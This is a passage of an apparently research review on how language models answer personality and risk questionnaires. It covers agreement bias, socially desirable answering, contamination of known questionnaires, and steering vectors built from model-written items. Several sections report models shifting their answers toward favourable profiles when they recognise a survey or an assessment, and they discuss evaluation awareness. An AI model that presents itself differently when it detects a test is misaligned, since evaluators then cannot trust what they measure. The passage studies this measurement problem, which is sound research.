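The pattern persisted in ten combinations of prompt settings, with $r$ between −0.83 and −0.95. The researchers varied whether the model saw the earlier items, whether they took its answer from its written response or its next-token probabilities, and whether the answer scale was reversed. Reversing the scale for every item can't remove the pattern, because a model biased towards the last option then tends to disagree with every item, and its answers still shift in the same direction.

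Misread negations could have produced a similar pattern, since many reverse-keyed items contain a "not". When the researchers recalculated the correlations for the personality inventory using only reverse-keyed items without negation, the correlations changed by at most 0.08. One of the risk questionnaires, which measures impulsivity, has explicit negation in only one of its 30 items.

*From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) offers a different explanation for high alphas in model-generated answers. It reports a mean alpha of 0.87 for models and 0.75 for people, and interprets the difference as evidence that models avoid human noise such as inattention. Less noise would raise alpha, but so would a bias shared across items, and alpha alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

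*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) attributes the models' high alpha to the narrow range of their answers. The median model's answers varied about half as much as people's, and alpha was higher than the human value in 79% of the combinations of model and scale. But a narrow range can't by itself raise alpha, because moving every answer halfway towards its item's average leaves the correlations between items unchanged. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), the models' variances were roughly half the human ones and the lowest category was almost absent, yet alpha stayed within 0.02 of the human values. In a simulation, narrowing human-like answers to the models' range lowered alpha by about 0.055. A higher alpha therefore requires items that correlate more strongly. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) suggests that a high mean correlation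 combined with small item variances points to stereotyped profiles, in which the items rise and fall together.

Alpha can also be high when the items don't group as the questionnaire's design assumes. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, GPT-4 answered a 60-item personality test as 100 different personas. Its average alpha was 0.90 or more, compared with 0.87 for people. The researchers then tested the assumed structure, in which each trait has three sub-scales. The fit index, which should reach 0.95, was 0.90 for people and at most 0.55 for GPT-4, so they concluded that GPT-4's alphas could not be interpreted as reliability.

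### Larger and proprietary models

The bias would matter less if it affected only small models. Across the 46 open models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the size of the bias correlated with log parameter count at between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait. None of these correlations was significant, but the threshold for significance with 46 models is about 0.29, so a modest decline with size is quite possible. Splitting the models at 7.5 billion parameters hardly changed the link between response orthogonality and consistency.

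The ten proprietary models were three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok. They had less bias than the open models on all five traits, though the difference was significant only for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their median bias matched that of individual people on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

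Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average person and found that even the proprietary models were consistently more biased. They prefer this comparison because averaging removes the noise in individual answers. But averaging also cancels real biases when some people lean towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so it understates how biased individuals are.

The same caution applies to their comparison of profiles. On instruments with enough forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, they scored each respondent once from each set. On their index of the bias behind the gap between the two scores, the average person scored 0.09, while proprietary models averaged 0.23 and open models 0.48. Models showed more bias on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality ones (0.30). In one of the gambling tasks, however, all problems with one keying involved gains and all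 those with the other involved losses, so a model that treats losses differently from gains would show a gap even without this bias.

### Agreeing, saying no and handling negation

Earlier studies had reported biases in particular directions. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* gave the Item Pool's 50 items to three models and compared them with about a million people. The researchers defined agree bias as the mean of the forward-keyed items minus the recoded mean of the reverse-keyed ones. On a five-point scale this is

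$$F - (6 - R) = F + R - 6 = 2\hat b$$

or twice the bias in the method above. GPT-4 scored 0.6 and both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, which correspond to biases of 0.3 and 0.75. People averaged close to zero. GPT-4's agree bias was larger than that of 89% of people, which was not a significant difference.

The measure pools five traits with unequal keying, so differences between traits can look like response bias. Emotional stability supplies only 2 of the 26 forward-keyed items but 8 of the 24 reverse-keyed ones. A respondent with no response bias who scores 2 on emotional stability and 4 on the other traits would therefore average 3.85 on the forward-keyed items and 3.33 on the reverse-keyed items after reverse scoring, and would appear to have an agree bias of about 0.5. Calculating the bias separately for each trait avoids this.

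Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reported that the models tended to answer "no". He gave five models nine classification tasks based on legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question came in several forms, such as a choice between "Valid" and "Void", "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, all five models gave the equivalent of the second option, such as "Void", more often when asked a yes/no question. The increase ranged from 31% for Llama 3.3 70B to 203% for Mistral Small. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

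Part of this increase may come from the order of options in the neutral question, which always listed the same one first. A preference for the first option would have inflated that option's count there but not in the yes/no version.

In Braun's study, a "no" to "Do you disagree?" corresponds to the first option in the neutral version. A consistent model would therefore have said "no" as often as it had chosen the first option, but all five models said it less often. Braun also concluded that models say "no" regardless of what it means, because four of the five said it more often than they had chosen the second option, which actually corresponds to "yes".

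The English counts allow a fairer test. One question asks whether the model agrees and the other whether it disagrees, so a model that answers by content alone answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other, for a "yes" rate of 50% over both.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | "Yes" over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
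| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

On this comparison, four of the five models leaned towards "yes" and GPT-4o barely leaned at all. This is not enough to conclude that the models have a "yes" bias, since a model could have misread "disagree". But it shows that the "no" finding depends heavily on the choice of comparison.

Questions with known answers help separate a preference for a word from an inability to handle negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tested 29 models on short valid and invalid inferences, such as whether someone who is probably coming to a party might be there. Half of the questions were affirmative ("Is it true that...?") and half were negated ("Is it false that...?"). The paper measured bias toward "yes" as accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" minus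 accuracy on those whose answer is "no". The bias ranged from −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model to +0.84 for the smallest Qwen 3 model. It was −0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and +0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Overall accuracy can hide a bias toward one answer. The smallest Qwen 3 model scored 54.8% overall but only 9.5% on questions whose correct answer was "no". The benchmark therefore uses the lower of a model's accuracies on "yes" and "no" questions as a "competence floor", which is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and the best reached 0.675. Only ten exceeded 0.5 on the affirmative questions alone, so negation can't fully explain the low scores. The evaluation turned off step-by-step reasoning where possible, and the models might have done better with it.

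Wording still mattered a great deal, with models averaging 52.3% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". A question such as "Is it not correct that...?" invites agreement and is ambiguous even for people. An evaluator who writes reverse-keyed items by inserting "not" may therefore mistake a misreading for response bias.

### Several preferences in one estimate

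These results conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. In Meyer and colleagues' formula, bias is a tendency to choose the high end of a scale. A model could do this because it favours the word "agree", large numbers or the last option, or because it tends to accept any statement. On an agreement scale, only the tendency to accept any statement is acquiescence in the psychologist's sense.

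Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separated the response preferences behind yes-no bias in ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Huang presented 20 moral dilemmas in about 1.35 million prompts, asking whether the model approved of an action or opposed it, and swapped the printed order of "yes" and "no". Other versions used neutral labels such as A and B for the two verdicts. These changes isolated what Huang calls verdict attachment, a preference for affirming whatever the question proposes, whichever label stands for it.

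On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an apparent bias of −0.91 towards "no". Of this, −0.70 came from the words and −0.21 from their position, and its verdict attachment was close to zero. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had an apparent bias of only −0.08 but a verdict attachment of +0.42, the largest of all. Luna would have ranked among the least biased models in a test with paired yes/no questions. In such a test, saying "yes" always means affirming, so a pull towards affirming and a pull away from the word "yes" could cancel out.

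More reasoning reduced Luna's verdict attachment from +0.42 to +0.22, but its apparent bias hardly changed. Maximum reasoning nearly removed Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference for a position, but its preference for a word remained. Every model showed at least one nonzero component in every setting tested.

Huang also found that bias depends on how close the decision is, whereas the additive formula assumes that it shifts every answer equally. He modelled the probability of choosing an action as

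$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm a)/s}}$$

where $\theta$ is now the model's stance from −1 to +1, $a$ is the push from the question's form, and $s$ measures how gradually the model moves from rejecting to accepting. With $a = 0.2$ and $s = 0.3$, a model with no preference chooses the action 66% of the time under one form and 34% under the other. With a strong stance of 0.9, the figures are 98% and 91%. A questionnaire full of items on which models have firm views may therefore show little bias, and the same model may be easily swayed by the wording of a harder item.

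Response bias also varies with language. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found an average bias of 0.11 towards "no" across models and languages when questions were plain. The size of the bias depended mostly on the particular combination of model and language, and its direction varied when questions were negative. A correction estimated for one model in English may therefore be wrong for the same model in another language.

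Questionnaires written for models also have trouble separating trait from response bias. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) describes one with reverse-keyed items and pairs of opposite statements. The questionnaire's acquiescence index still had correlations of 0.44 to 0.64 with its main scale, so the two shared roughly 20% to 40% of their variance.

Meyer and colleagues propose reversing the answer scale on only half of the items, though nobody has yet tested this. A preference for the last option or the largest number would shift scores on the two halves in opposite directions and cancel out, and evaluators would not have to write new statements. By Huang's distinctions, this would not remove a preference for affirming statements, so evaluators would still need reverse-keyed items.

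### What a share of variance can support

The 81–90% describes differences between models and is easily mistaken for a description of each one. Suppose every model had an agreeableness of about 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and biases with a standard deviation of 0.5. The bias share would be

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 96\%$$

although every model was plainly agreeable. If developers train their models towards similar manners, the models will differ little in the trait, and the share will be high for that reason alone. To judge one model, an evaluator should look at its own trait and bias estimates. In the actual data most trait estimates were close to the midpoint, so this example does not rescue the profiles that people have reported, but it does limit what the percentage can prove.

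The study also treated each model as a single respondent and used its default behaviour. Studies that assign a model many personas create a different kind of variation, so their alphas measure something different. Several of the 56 models were different sizes of the same family, so they probably weren't fully independent, and the true uncertainty is larger than the reported intervals.

The models answered at temperature zero, which amounts to greedy decoding, so a model that slightly prefers one option chooses it every time. This could exaggerate a weak bias. However, the link between response orthogonality and consistency also appeared when the researchers measured the models' answer probabilities directly, and Braun and Huang found large effects of wording at a temperature of 1.

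The questionnaires covered only personality and risk, and many of their items are odd questions to ask a language model. "I like to go to parties", for example, presupposes a body and a social life. A model with no basis for an answer may respond out of habit, as a person might when asked about an unfamiliar product. In that case, the bias shows that the questionnaire is unsuitable, and the model might respond consistently to items that suit it better.

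There is some evidence that it would. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant or how concrete each word is. Wulff also worked on the questionnaire study. Every model rated every word five times on each scale, so they could split the rating $y_{ijk}$ of word $i$ by model $j$ on repetition $k$ into

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

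The term $\tau_i$ is the part of word $i$'rating that the models share, $\beta_j$ is model $j$'s overall tendency to give high or low ratings, and $\iota_{ij}$ is the part specific to model $j$'s rating of word $i$. On average, $\iota_{ij}$ made up 16.9% of the variance, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for how strongly a word suggests men or women. A model's $\iota_{ij}$ values on one scale were also easier to predict from its own values on the other scales than from another model's values.

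Some of that 16.9% could still be a response habit. The term $\beta_j$ captures only a constant shift, and a model that uses more of the scale may have no such shift. On a nine-point scale, it might rate words at 2 and 8 that others rate at 3 and 7, and the formula would count these differences as specific to those words. Word ratings also don't show how a model behaves, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict anything else it does.

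The trait estimate from a questionnaire includes anything else that pushes answers to opposite statements in opposite directions, such as a tendency to give the answer that sounds best.

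## Recognised questionnaires and socially desirable answers

Someone who always gives the answer that sounds best will agree with "Am interested in people" and disagree with "Insult people". Both answers raise the agreeableness score, just as they would for a truly agreeable person. Psychologists call it socially desirable responding when people answer to look good by common standards instead of describing how they behave.

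Balanced keying can't remove it. Let $s$ be a respondent's pull towards the high end of a trait because that end sounds better. If the other symbols keep their meaning from Meyer and colleagues' method, the mean forward and reverse answers become

$$F = \theta + s + b, \qquad R = 2m - \theta - s + b$$

and the trait estimate is

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F - R}{2} = \theta + s$$

The response bias $b$ drops out of the estimate, but all of $s$ stays in. On a five-point scale, a respondent with an agreeableness of 3.0 and an $s$ of 1.2 gets the same estimate as one with an agreeableness of 4.2 and an $s$ of 0. For neuroticism, people approve of low scores, so $s$ is negative.

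To give socially desirable answers, a model must be able to identify which option people approve of. The statement itself is often enough, for example when it describes insulting people. The model may also have been trained on the questionnaire, since popular ones are easy to find online with their scoring rules. This problem is known as contamination.

### How well models know the questionnaires

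In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models five tasks about four well-known questionnaires: the Big Five Inventory (personality), the Portrait Values Questionnaire, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad (manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy).

Two tasks tested memory of the items. In the first, the researchers gave the model only a questionnaire's name and an item number, and it had to reproduce the item. They scored the model's answer by its cosine similarity to the original, which is higher the closer two texts are in meaning. In the second, the model had to fill in an item's most informative word, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved".

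Two more tasks covered scoring. The model had to name the trait that an item measures and state how many points each answer option earns. In the last task, it received an item and a target score and had to pick the option that would produce that score.

| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the item (similarity) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a general definition of the trait |
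| Fill in the key word (success rate) | 39% | 79% | No clean baseline |
| Name the trait (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
| Give the points for each option (mean error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
| Hit a requested score (mean error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

The average model showed little memory of the wording, because a general definition of the trait resembled the items just as closely as the model's attempts to reproduce them. Han and colleagues single out the values questionnaire as one of the two most contaminated, but the models' average similarity on it was 0.37, below the 0.41 for a general definition. GPT-5, however, clearly remembered some items, with a similarity of 0.67 on the Big Five Inventory. Results on the key-word task are harder to interpret, since a model can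 sometimes infer the missing word from the rest of the sentence.

Models could do well on the scoring tasks either by remembering the questionnaire or by understanding its items. A model that has never seen the Big Five Inventory could still assign a statement about worrying to neuroticism, especially when the prompt lists the five traits. The prompts also told models to reverse-code items where necessary. Newly written items in the same style would help to separate the two explanations, because memory would help only with the old ones.

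The study is therefore better evidence that models can work out which answer gives which score than that they have memorised the tests. That ability could help a model give socially desirable answers whether or not it has memorised the tests. GPT-5 hit every score the researchers requested on the Big Five Inventory, so it could produce any profile. But a model that can produce a flattering profile on request may not do so when simply asked to describe itself.

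### Showing more items at once

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested whether models shift their answers without being asked to. They gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool in batches of one to 20 items, with a new conversation for each batch. A single statement gives a model little sign that it is taking a personality test, but 20 in a row make this obvious. GPT-4's scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, changed as follows.

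| Trait | One item at a time | 20 items at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

All five moved in the direction that people approve of, by an average of 0.81 points, or 1.22 human standard deviations. When shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey shifted its answers to single items about as much as showing it five items at once.

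Agreement bias could explain part of the shift. The researchers therefore rewrote the questionnaire so that every item was reverse-keyed, mostly by adding negations. The average shift fell to 0.38 points, compared with 0.76 when every item was forward-keyed. Averaging the two versions cancels any pull towards agreeing and leaves about 0.57 points. By this rough calculation, desirability accounts for most of the shift. The negated items may also have confused GPT-4, which would make 0.57 too low.

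Paraphrasing the items made little difference, so the effect did not depend on memorised wording. Recognising the survey did not alone determine the size of the effect either. When the batch size increased from one item to ten, Claude 3 Opus shifted by 0.41 points and Claude 3 Haiku by 0.22, while GPT-3.5 shifted by 0.34 although it recognised the survey only 45% of the time. Llama 2 shifted by 0.12 and Llama 3 by 0.67, so two models that score similarly on single items can score quite differently when many items are presented together.

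Salecha and colleagues interpret the shift as a bias triggered when a model infers that it is being evaluated. Their data also fit another explanation. GPT-4's single-item scores were mostly near 3, the midpoint, which is a natural answer if the model treats an isolated "Make friends easily" as not applicable. A page of such statements may instead prompt it to answer as the pleasant character its developers trained. When items come in batches, a model can also keep its answers consistent with those it has just given.

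### What newer models do

These models are now out of date, but the effect has not disappeared. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1, on manipulativeness (Machiavellianism), narcissism and psychopathy. For each trait, the models answered about 1,000 questions, each describing an everyday situation. The researchers shuffled the four answer options, two of which were typical of someone high in the trait and two of someone low in it.

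The baseline prompt said that the answers were private and would not be judged. Another version said that the answers would help decide whether the respondent got a job at a psychological treatment centre. It did not say how to answer, but most models scored lower on manipulativeness and narcissism, and all seven scored lower on psychopathy, though some psychopathy scores were already near the minimum at baseline. A prompt about a court's decision on release from custody had weaker effects, and two models' psychopathy scores rose.

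The researchers also described an assessment for a senior manager who would have to make decisions that hurt employees, and most models scored higher on manipulativeness and narcissism. Both job prompts announced an assessment, so awareness of being assessed can't by itself explain why scores fell in one case and rose in the other. The models' answers moved towards the profile that suited the job, which could be impression management or ordinary role-play, where the model answers as a therapist or a ruthless manager would. A prompt that gave the model the job without mentioning an assessment would help distinguish the two, but Popa and colleagues did not include one.

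Models can also favour socially desirable answers when they describe other people. *PACIFIC* (2026) had a model infer users' personality traits from their stated preferences. The model identified every high score correctly but only 0–40% of the low ones, such as a preference for routine over new experiences. The paper attributes this to training on human feedback, which may lead a model to treat low scores as criticism.

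### Noticing a test

"Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet often identified the precise purpose of tests of its values and conduct when shown the transcripts. The evidence for smaller open models is weaker. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 such models, with up to 32 billion parameters, classify 500 chat transcripts as tests or real use. Twenty-four of the models did better than chance. The best reached an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people and 0.5 for guessing.

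Much of this success came from a shortcut. Test prompts often have recognisable features, such as lettered options, so a model can classify them by format. Nayan and colleagues therefore used a second dataset that included real requests written like benchmark questions and test questions written casually. On this dataset, the best AUC fell to 0.622, and the AUC of Gemma 2 9B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Questionnaires have an even more recognisable format than most tests, so a model can notice one from its format alone.

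A model can recognise the questionnaire format without believing that it is being tested, since a user might paste a personality quiz into a chat for fun. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) classifies these two inferences separately in models' written reasoning and does not count either as evidence for the other. Written reasoning also doesn't reveal every case of awareness, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes its rates of stated awareness as lower bounds.

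Awareness of a test may not change a model's behaviour in the way critics expect. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it added that the situation was real. The first drop looks like good behaviour for an examiner, but either sentence may simply have made the models more cautious. The experiment used harmful requests, so it does not show how the same sentences would affect answers to personality items.

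### Choosing between equally flattering statements

On a rating scale, respondents can claim to have every desirable trait. Psychologists can prevent this with forced choice, in which respondents choose the more accurate of two statements. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built a forced-choice questionnaire for language models, pairing statements that were similarly desirable.

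They started with 98 statements from the Item Pool and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each one is, from 1 to 9. To check these ratings, they also had the models rate 100 adjectives that people had already rated, and the models' ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.95. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs of statements that concern different traits but have almost the same rating. One pair is "Get chores done right away" (conscientiousness) and "Make friends easily" (extraversion), both rated 8.07. Unflattering statements are also paired with each other, such as "Worry about things" (2.70) and "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas" (2.63). The respondent compares the two statements on a seven-point scale, from the left one being much more accurate to the right one being much more accurate.

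Matching works because the desirability of the two statements cancels out. Suppose a statement's appeal is $u + \lambda d$, where $u$ is how well it describes the respondent, $d$ is its desirability and $\lambda$ is how much the respondent cares about looking good. The comparison then depends on

$$(u_R - u_L) + \lambda(d_R - d_L)$$

for the right and left statements. When $d_R$ and $d_L$ are nearly equal, even a large $\lambda$ has almost no effect.

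Okada and colleagues tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people whose trait levels the researchers had set, and answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. The models also rated the same 60 statements one by one on a Likert scale. The researchers measured bias as the average shift between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of the shifts across the 50 people.

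The shift was significant in all 45 comparisons (five traits in each of nine models) with the Likert scale, but in 4 of the 45 with forced choice. However, forced choice gave a less accurate picture of the people the models were playing. The correlation between estimated and true trait levels was usually lower than with the Likert scale, though it mostly stayed above 0.50.

Forced choice collected only 30 answers from each respondent, while the Likert scale collected 60. This makes it harder for forced choice to recover the true profiles, as Okada and colleagues acknowledge. It may also make the format look more resistant to bias than it is, because noisier estimates increase the standard deviation and so reduce the measured shift. Forced choice is also harder to score. If an evaluator simply counts the choices, each pair adds a fixed number of points, so a high score on one trait forces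 a lower score on another. The researchers avoided this by fitting a statistical model to the answers of all nine AI models together, which someone evaluating a single AI model could not easily do.

The format can also hide a model's good conduct. In all 30 pairs, either both statements describe the approved end of their traits or both describe the disapproved end. If a model really is kinder, calmer and more diligent than average, "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" are both more accurate descriptions of it, so it may still choose the same statement as an average model. The pairs therefore remove much of the evidence of general good conduct along with the faking. They mainly preserve relative differences, such as whether a model is more sociable than it is orderly.

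The experiment does not show how much bias the format removes when nobody tells the model to fake its answers. Matching also relies on general standards of desirability, but in an application for an accounting job, the statement about chores would sound better than the one about friends.

### Hiding the question in a vignette

Social scientists often measure prejudice indirectly because few people admit to it. In a factorial survey, respondents judge short descriptions of people, called vignettes. Several attributes vary independently across vignettes, so a regression can estimate the effect of each one with the others held constant. Because so many details change, human respondents are also less likely to notice what the study is about.

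*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* gave four such surveys to people and to eleven models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. In one, the respondent was a landlord who rated how likely they were, on a five-point scale, to invite an applicant to view a property. The applicants differed in gender, occupation, hobby and other attributes. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who were not trans. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated them 0.18 points lower before it was trained to follow instructions, and 0.05 points higher afterwards.

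The researchers suspected that the word "trans" had triggered a response learned in training, and that the vignettes had not hidden their subject from the models. To check, they ran two other tests. The first asks questions that give too little information to answer, so a stereotyped guess reveals bias. The models mostly leaned towards the stereotype, but the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or more did so only slightly for gender identity. In the second, models continued sentences from Wikipedia and wrote more toxic text about African Americans than about European Americans. Instruction-tuned models therefore did not favour disadvantaged groups in general, although the vignettes alone suggested that they often did.

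The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The Mistral model rated trans women 0.17 points higher before instruction training and 0.15 higher after it, so that training can't have caused its preference. However, models without instruction training gave many unusable answers, so their results are less certain. The three tests also covered different groups and situations, so a real difference between tasks could look like concealment.

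Vignettes separate the effects of attributes that usually occur together, such as nationality and religion, but they need many answers. The landlord survey had 1,024 vignettes, and each model answered every vignette 200 times in each of two scale directions, for a total of 409,600 answers per model.

### Checking whether the answers can be trusted

Clinical questionnaires often contain validity scales, which flag untrustworthy answers before anyone interprets the results. *MindShift* (2025) gave language models the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long clinical test, and used one of these scales to detect inconsistent answers. Models that scored above 80 on it had untrustworthy profiles. The scale can catch haphazard answering, but a model that always picks the socially desirable answer would pass because its answers are consistent.

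Other validity scales are designed to detect implausibly virtuous claims. Hardly any adult can honestly say "I have never taken anything that belonged to someone else", so people who agree with many such statements are probably trying to impress. A chatbot could agree with that statement truthfully, so a high score does not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. *The Personality Trap* (2026) notes that the EPQR-A, a short personality questionnaire that researchers have given to models, also includes a social-desirability component.

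*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) checks models using answers an evaluator can verify instead of claims of virtue. Twenty models answered 524 questions from a battery of cognitive tests. After most answers, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet that it was correct. A model failed the check if it kept at least 95% of its wrong answers, withdrew at least half of its correct answers, or withdrew correct answers more often than wrong ones. Four models failed, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

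As evidence that the check works, Cacioli reports the correlation between keeping an answer and being correct, which averaged 0.18 among the 16 models that passed and −0.20 among the four that failed. But three of the four failed because they withdrew correct answers more often than wrong ones, which necessarily makes the correlation negative, so the comparison is partly circular. The negative average also comes almost entirely from DeepSeek-R1, which had a correlation of −0.80, while the other three were close to zero.

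The check can also miss uninformative answers. A simulated program that kept a random 80% of its answers passed, although its choices were unrelated to which answers were correct. The most important limitation is that the method needs questions with known answers, so it can show that a model's reports of confidence are worthless but can't test whether the same model's answers about kindness are honest. Cacioli also set the thresholds using these 20 models and describes the thresholds as provisional.

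### When the desirable answer is accurate

Developers train chat models to be polite and patient, so a model that denies insulting people may be right. A flattering answer is an artefact only if it differs from how the model behaves, and a high score alone can't show that. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) concludes from earlier research that models' scores are stable enough to compare, but that this stability does not establish that the scores mean the same thing as a person's would.

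A score that changes with the number of items presented together is more informative, but it doesn't show which result is accurate. GPT-4's agreeableness rose from 3.64 on single items to 4.41 in batches of 20, and the two scores can't both be accurate measures of one fixed trait. The lower score isn't necessarily the accurate one. If people who read GPT-4's ordinary conversations would rate its agreeableness at 4.4, the single items understated it and the batches of 20 corrected this.

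For some items, neither agreeing nor disagreeing can be accurate. A chatbot has no chores, so "Get chores done right away" does not describe anything it does. If it agrees, it may be describing the character it plays or an ideal person. The answer could still predict something, such as how the model writes about its habits in a story, but an evaluator would have to test that before treating the answer as a measure of conscientiousness.

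Whether a score is misleading also depends on where the model is used. A company might deploy a model with a prompt much like the one about the treatment centre, and a low psychopathy score under that prompt may correctly describe how the model treats patients there. The score would be misleading if the model behaved that way only when the prompt mentioned an assessment. A model that favours a trans applicant in a vignette may do the same for a real landlord whose application form asks about gender, but the vignette does not test how the model would treat an applicant whose gender identity it could only infer from the way the letter was written.

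## Evidence from inside the model

The tests described so far change a model's input and record its answers. Researchers who can run a model on their own computers can also record the numbers it computes while processing an item, and alter them to see whether the answer changes. Two studies that did this are directly relevant to spurious cues, and both used questionnaire items written mostly by a language model.

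### Items written by a model

These items come from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which Perez and colleagues published in 2022. They cover more than 100 views and inclinations, including narcissism, an interest in music and a desire for power, with about 1,000 items for each. In many items, the model reads a statement, such as "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say it. In others, it chooses between two written replies labelled A and B.

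*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, an analysis from a 2024 research training programme, describes how the part of the dataset about AI risk was made. It has about 24,500 items in 16 categories, such as power-seeking and willingness to cooperate with other AIs. People wrote about a third of them. For the rest, the developers gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude a description of the behaviour and a few example questions, and asked it to write a new one. They made the answer key by separately asking a language model which answer showed the behaviour. Crowd workers checked only samples. Evaluators use the share of a model's answers that match the key to measure how inclined it is towards the behaviour, so a model that picks the power-seeking answer on 70 items out of 100 counts as 70% inclined to seek power.

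If the human-written and model-written items in a category measure the same thing, a model should score about the same on both. The 2024 analysis found average gaps of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. The largest gap was on power-seeking, where Haiku scored 25% on the human-written items and 88% on the model-written ones.

A scoring error may explain much of that gap. The researchers also found inverted answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking, but don't report which version had the inverted keys or whether they corrected them before the comparison. If one of the two keys was still inverted, Haiku's true scores would be either 25% and 12% or 75% and 88%, and the gap would shrink from 63 points to 13.

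The researchers also found that some questions appeared more than ten times and that a few answer options contained hints such as "PICK THIS". The human-written items always ended with "Answer:" and the model-written ones never did, so a difference in scores could come from the format. When the researchers had a newer model write new items, the average gap in scores fell to 2 or 3 points, but only after they told it to use the same topics as the human writers.

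The human-written items are not a reliable standard either. The researchers had GPT-4o mini rate the items for quality, and the human-written ones averaged 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones. They also asked it for the most and the least power-seeking answer to each item, and did the same for the other categories. An item can't measure an inclination if its answer stays the same under both instructions. Items about self-awareness often failed this test because the alternative answer was a claim, such as loving spicy food, that models would not make even when told to.

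### From two answers to a direction

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) introduced a common way to compute one. For each item $x_i$, researchers run the model twice on the same text, once with the answer that shows the trait filled in ($y_i^+$) and once with the other answer ($y_i^-$). They record the activations $a$ at the answer, at one chosen layer, and average the differences over $n$ items:

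$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-) \right]$$

The question is the same in both runs, so most of its effect should cancel, and averaging over hundreds of items reduces the noise from individual items. The researchers then add $\lambda v$ to the activations while the model answers a new item. A positive $\lambda$ should make the trait answer more likely, and a negative one should make it less likely.

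However, the two runs also differ in the answer label. Suppose that answering "Yes" instead of "No" changes the activations by $w$ whatever the statement says, and that showing the trait changes them by $t$. With the keying $k_i$ equal to $+1$ when "Yes" is the trait answer and $-1$ when "No" is, the difference for one item is

$$d_i = t + k_i w + \text{noise}$$

If "Yes" is the trait answer in a proportion $q$ of the items, the noise averages out and the steering vector is

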